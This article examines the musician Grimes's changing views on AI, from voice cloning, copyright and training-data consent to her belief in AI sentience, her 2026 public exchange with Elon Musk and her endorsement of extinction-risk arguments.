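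The singer Nika Danilova, who performs as Zola Jesus, called Grimes "the voice of silicon fascist privilege". Danilova used the term silicon fascism to mean a takeover by privileged people in technology, who end up controlling systems that used to be democratic. mxdwn's *Grimes Responds to Zola Jesus' Comments* (2019) reports that she also objected to people who attack a system they don't need but others need to survive. Devon Welsh, formerly of the band Majical Cloudz, called Grimes's predictions "silicon valley fascist propaganda", according to Exclaim!. Welsh pointed out that an Apple billboard featuring Grimes had loomed over the Montreal neighbourhood where their music scene used to be.

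Grimes later said "obsolete" was probably too aggressive and that she had been "just riffing", according to The Line of Best Fit. She agreed that a live human performer is one of the most moving things anyone can experience. But she defended thinking aloud about the future, arguing that people can't prevent bad outcomes unless they start to imagine good ones, Resident Advisor reports.

This answers the charge of cynicism reasonably well, but not Danilova's point about money. Many musicians depend on concerts for their income. Someone who plays to 50,000 people and appears in Apple's advertising can treat the end of concerts as a thought experiment without worrying about money.

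Holly Herndon, who had just made an album with AI, took neither side. She wrote that she was worried about "democratically unaccountable transnational companies" training people to understand culture the way a machine does, not about robot overlords. Grimes quickly thanked her and asked why she thought sentient AI was a fantasy, but did not address the point about companies. Grimes added that she had meant AGI, and agreed that "regular ai cannot fully replace humans", according to The Line of Best Fit.

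### AI and communism

On 2 June 2021 Grimes posted a TikTok video with a "proposition for the communists". She said that most of the communists she knew disliked AI, but that it was "actually the fastest path to communism" (Williams, 2021, *People are confused by Grimes' TikTok about technology and communism*). If people implemented it correctly, she said, AI could provide for everybody, and nobody would have to work. She added that it could also root out corruption and automate farming, and that enforced farming "is really not a vibe".

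The video bears on how artists would live if software took their work, though it isn't about art. In the world Grimes describes, a musician wouldn't need to sell anything. Her condition, "if implemented correctly", is the problem. One critic quoted by Music Feeds said she misunderstood power, because automating farms doesn't remove corruption. Abundance reaches everyone only if the owners of the machines share it, and she didn't explain why they would. Schroeder also found no real specifics, and reports in *Grimes trends thanks to her TikTok about AI and communism* that Grimes later said she was "not a communist!"

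In March 2026 she told Interview magazine that she had called capitalism the best system in the world a few years earlier and now took it back. By 2025 she had also become more concerned about AI's effect on work, complaining that hardly anybody was taking responsibility for what would happen as AI took people's jobs.

### Who gets to make art

Grimes's argument that AI lets more people make art began with the cost of equipment. On Carroll's podcast, she said that an album used to cost millions of dollars and that software had changed this, but that a good computer and professional music programs were still for the "upper middle class". She expected everyone to have the same tools within ten years. That prediction has held up well. The song generator Suno recently raised money at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to Herrera, and its users don't need a studio or an instrument.

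She later argued in Pirate Wires' *BASE REALITY* that gatekeeping in the art industries limits how much talent a civilisation can use. In her view, someone who makes a better final season of "Game of Thrones" should shoot to the top. She accepted that less gatekeeping puts established artists like her at more risk, but said she was happy to let the best work rise.

A fan can't legally release a new season of someone else's series without permission, so the argument depends on weaker copyright. In April 2023, Grimes said she liked the idea of killing copyright. By March 2026, she told Interview that it was important but could change a great deal, for instance so that people got paid for fan fiction. That position is much more moderate and closer to what she had done with her own voice.

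Grimes has argued for open competition, without promising that everyone will do well. She told TIME in February 2025 that she would like to put her best work up against the best songs by Elf.Tech users and let the public choose "the future Grimes". She thought she was ahead, though some of their songs had shaken her.

By April 2023 she no longer expected art to end. "Art will never be obsolete," she said, according to Hypebae's *Grimes Interviews Her Clone in CYBR Magazine's First AI Generated Cover*. She was talking to an AI clone of herself for a feature, and the magazine used AI for both the conversation and the pictures. The line may therefore not be her most considered statement, but it fits what she has said since.

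Okorafor put the best objection to Grimes in the Interview conversation. She argued that art belongs to the person who made it, and that someone who needs an apparatus to do something isn't really doing it. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Grimes needs a computer to make nearly all her music. The objection is more convincing when applied to software that makes the choices as well as the sounds.

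Grimes said she felt "conflicted" about AI tools levelling the playing field, because social media already rewards artists who crave attention over better ones who don't. She also thought that artists gain wisdom through difficulty, and that endless shortcuts are bad for people, especially children. This is hard to reconcile with wanting the best work to win regardless of how it was made.

### What she likes and dislikes about the tools

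Grimes is most enthusiastic about using AI to make pictures. She told TIME that she had a "Midjourney addiction" and sometimes spent three days at a time with the image generator. She was using it to design a digital girl group, and liked being able to change every colour in a picture, which takes a long time by hand. A year later she told Interview magazine that this was a hobby and "not professional".

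She has had much less success with music. She told TIME that she had made about 1,000 AI songs, and that one was really good and another was an "accidental masterpiece" but more or less unlistenable. These were presumably experiments, since she says she doesn't use AI in her released music.

In her October 2025 post about "Artificial Angels", Grimes complained that the apps had lost their "cool ai artifacts" and said she would use AI for experimental sounds if the companies allowed those glitches back. Otherwise, she said, it might be good for removing background noise or for jokes. Ragusa quotes her as fearing that AI music was "a bit slop oriented", which seemed to her the opposite of innovation, though she thought it could still be innovative.

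"Slop" is the usual insult for AI content made with little care. Eight months earlier she had told TIME that "the AI slop is great", by which she meant that it had annoyed people into caring about artists again in 2024. She gave no evidence for this, but Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music Group, made a similar prediction on stage with her in Aspen in June 2026. He expected a glut of slop to send audiences looking for human-only services.

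In Aspen, Grimes urged artists to think of their work as the work of philosophers and poets. She said they were lucky to live through such extreme change, since most artists never get a great historical event to interpret. That is a more hopeful version of what she told Carroll about the last artists.

### Training data, consent and pay

Many artists object that companies trained AI on their work without asking. Around 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, signed an open letter in 2024 against what they called an "assault on human creativity". That same year, Sony Music warned hundreds of AI companies not to train on its content without permission.

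Grimes supports letting artists opt out of AI training. When she accepted an award from TIME in Dubai on 10 February 2025, she praised Have I Been Trained, Herndon's tool for removing work from training data. Only a couple of major companies had agreed to use it. Four days later, TIME's interviewer asked whether she would try to persuade other companies. She said she wouldn't push hard or campaign for a law, because regulation might cause "us" to lose an arms race, but that anyone willing to do so should.

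Later in the same interview she called the arms race argument "very dangerous", because fear of China or Russia pushes everybody to build faster. She was right to be suspicious of it, but she had just used it herself as a reason not to press for artists' rights.

Her other argument was that letting artists opt out would barely affect the companies. She said that if 400 people removed their art, it wouldn't make a meaningful difference, and it would spare artists a lot of emotional pain. That number is almost certainly too low, since the open letter alone had half that many names and Sony could withdraw a huge catalogue by itself. An opt-out also means artists have to find out that a company has used their work and then object, whereas Grimes invited people to use her voice before they used it.

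Grimes told TIME that musicians' fears about AI, including those about income, were "somewhat founded" but at times overblown. She expected streaming services to fill up with easy-listening slop, and thought some companies would be happy to push it. She thought AI would probably be worst for session musicians, who play on other people's records, and this made her "meaningfully sad". She thought traditional music might even stop being a paid profession.

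As a remedy, Grimes proposes using a blockchain system to record how much each person contributed to a song and divide the royalties automatically, as she says she did for some GrimesAI songs. This could help people who work on a new recording, but not a guitarist whom nobody hires. It also wouldn't pay the people whose old recordings trained the software unless somebody could measure how much each of them had contributed.

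### "We're building gods"

Grimes objects to how some people in AI talk about their work. In the Interview conversation, she described hearing everyone say "We're building gods" and wondering why they assumed they were so much lesser. She said that people are responsible for creating AI, and that if they act as though nobody had a hand in it, they give up their responsibility, pride and agency.

The point about pride is debatable, since people can make something that surpasses them. The point about responsibility is better, because people can ask a company why it released a product but can't hold a god to account.

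She hasn't always followed her own advice. She had told Carroll that AI might run away from us until "we become irrelevant". In 2025 she told TIME she was surprised there wasn't more AI worship already, and suggested, perhaps as a joke, that "we need some enlightened AI gods". Even in the 2026 conversation she compared AI's arrival to monotheism taking over the Western world. She seems to accept comparisons on that scale but dislike grovelling to AI.

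She also thinks current AI systems are sentient. When Okorafor said she knew they weren't, Grimes answered, "I honestly think they are", then added that she was biased and might have "AI psychosis", a popular term for losing touch with reality through chatbot use. Her evidence was that some models describe themselves as conscious and discuss moral philosophy at a high level. This is weak evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their own consciousness and discussing moral philosophy.

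Her belief affects her taste in art. On 6 March 2026, she said AI art had moved her only a few times, when an AI wrote poetically or described its own experience. "I don't care about humans using generative AI," she said. Ten days later, however, she praised on X clips that Gossip Goblin had made with generative AI, and she soon appeared in his film.

That post is the closest she has come to commenting publicly on the film. As Takahashi reported it, the casting announcement quoted London but not her, and the other reports on her role don't quote her either. She may have liked his work enough to make an exception.

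### The exchange with Musk

On 18 November 2026, Grimes criticised Elon Musk on X over Claudia, an AI-generated influencer who sings about being artificial. Musk had praised one of Claudia's performances, writing that "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system", the part of the brain involved in emotion and desire.

Grimes wrote, "The fixation on fake women feels like cope," as quoted in Landymore's *Elon Musk Short Circuits After Grimes Calls Out His Obsession* (2026). She said she was a fan of Claudia, but that it was an alien creature, not a woman, and people could do better than reducing it to a "sex slave". IBTimes UK's *Grimes Exposes Elon Musk's AI Fantasy Obsession* (2026) adds that she accused Musk of sending mixed messages about birth rates, presumably because he often warns that people are having too few children.

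The headline of Inquisitr's *Grimes publicly criticizes Elon Musk for promoting AI influencer Claudia* (2026) slightly misrepresents her criticism. Grimes objected to men treating Claudia, an AI singer, as a girlfriend, partly for the sake of real women and partly, it seems, for Claudia's. She didn't mind Claudia having fans, since she was a fan herself. Her concern for Claudia makes sense only if Claudia is someone who can be degraded, which Grimes believes and most people don't.

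She then argued with one of Musk's admirers, calling Musk an "unelected king" who should face his responsibility to society. She wrote that he had lost the Mandate of Heaven but could earn it back, referring to the old Chinese idea that heaven withdraws its approval from bad rulers. Musk replied that he didn't want to be king and that his rocket Starship had the mandate. He also told her to "Take the White Pill", with a link to a Claudia song of that name. Landymore places the "White Pill" reply before the posts about kingship, but judging by the ID numbers, Musk sent both replies within two minutes of each other, more than an hour and a half after she had called for him to step into the role.

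Grimes wrote that she would stop saying this in private and say it online, so she had evidently raised it with Musk before. Landymore thought she looked no better than Musk, because she had begged a former partner to be a better king. That is harsh, but it shows a gap in her thinking. Herndon had warned her in 2019 about powerful, unaccountable companies, and asking their owners to be magnanimous doesn't make the companies accountable.

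### AI companies and the danger

Dellinger's label is about art, and it is partly right. Grimes has promoted voice cloning and enjoys image generators, and according to Lawyer Monthly, she complained in Dubai that tech doesn't canonise its heroes. But he links the label to the TIME interview, in which she also says that AI might end traditional music as a paid profession, a point a booster would have left out. In May 2026, VICE more accurately described her feelings about AI as contradictory.

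She is choosier about AI companies than the label suggests. In the Interview conversation, she called OpenAI and Grok, Musk's chatbot, "scarier, less safe labs" and said people needed to support companies like Anthropic. She blamed the scarier labs' position partly on people who hate AI and refuse to have anything to do with it. Those people may not be to blame, since someone who boycotts all AI gives no money to OpenAI either. Her argument is stronger if she means that worried people should get involved in politics and the industry so that careless people don't make all the decisions.

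In 2023, while promoting her voice clone, Grimes backed a Center for AI Safety statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Uproxx reported. Her promotion of the clone didn't contradict the statement, because software that changes a singer's voice doesn't endanger anyone's life.

Her views on what to do about the danger are less clear. She told TIME that she was probably a "centrist", halfway between people who expect AI to end in disaster and people who want to build it as fast as possible. She opposed a pause and heavy regulation. She wanted more diplomacy, and she wanted each of the main developers to know what the others were doing. At the time, she mainly feared AI systems that make money for its own sake, not "some sort of demon AI".

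Later in 2025, Grimes endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity, and that governments should prevent anyone from building it. Grimes wrote that humans are living through their last period as the dominant species and have a brief window to decide what to do. She added that she was a fool to dedicate her life to anything else. She didn't say in the endorsement whether she had changed her mind about a pause.
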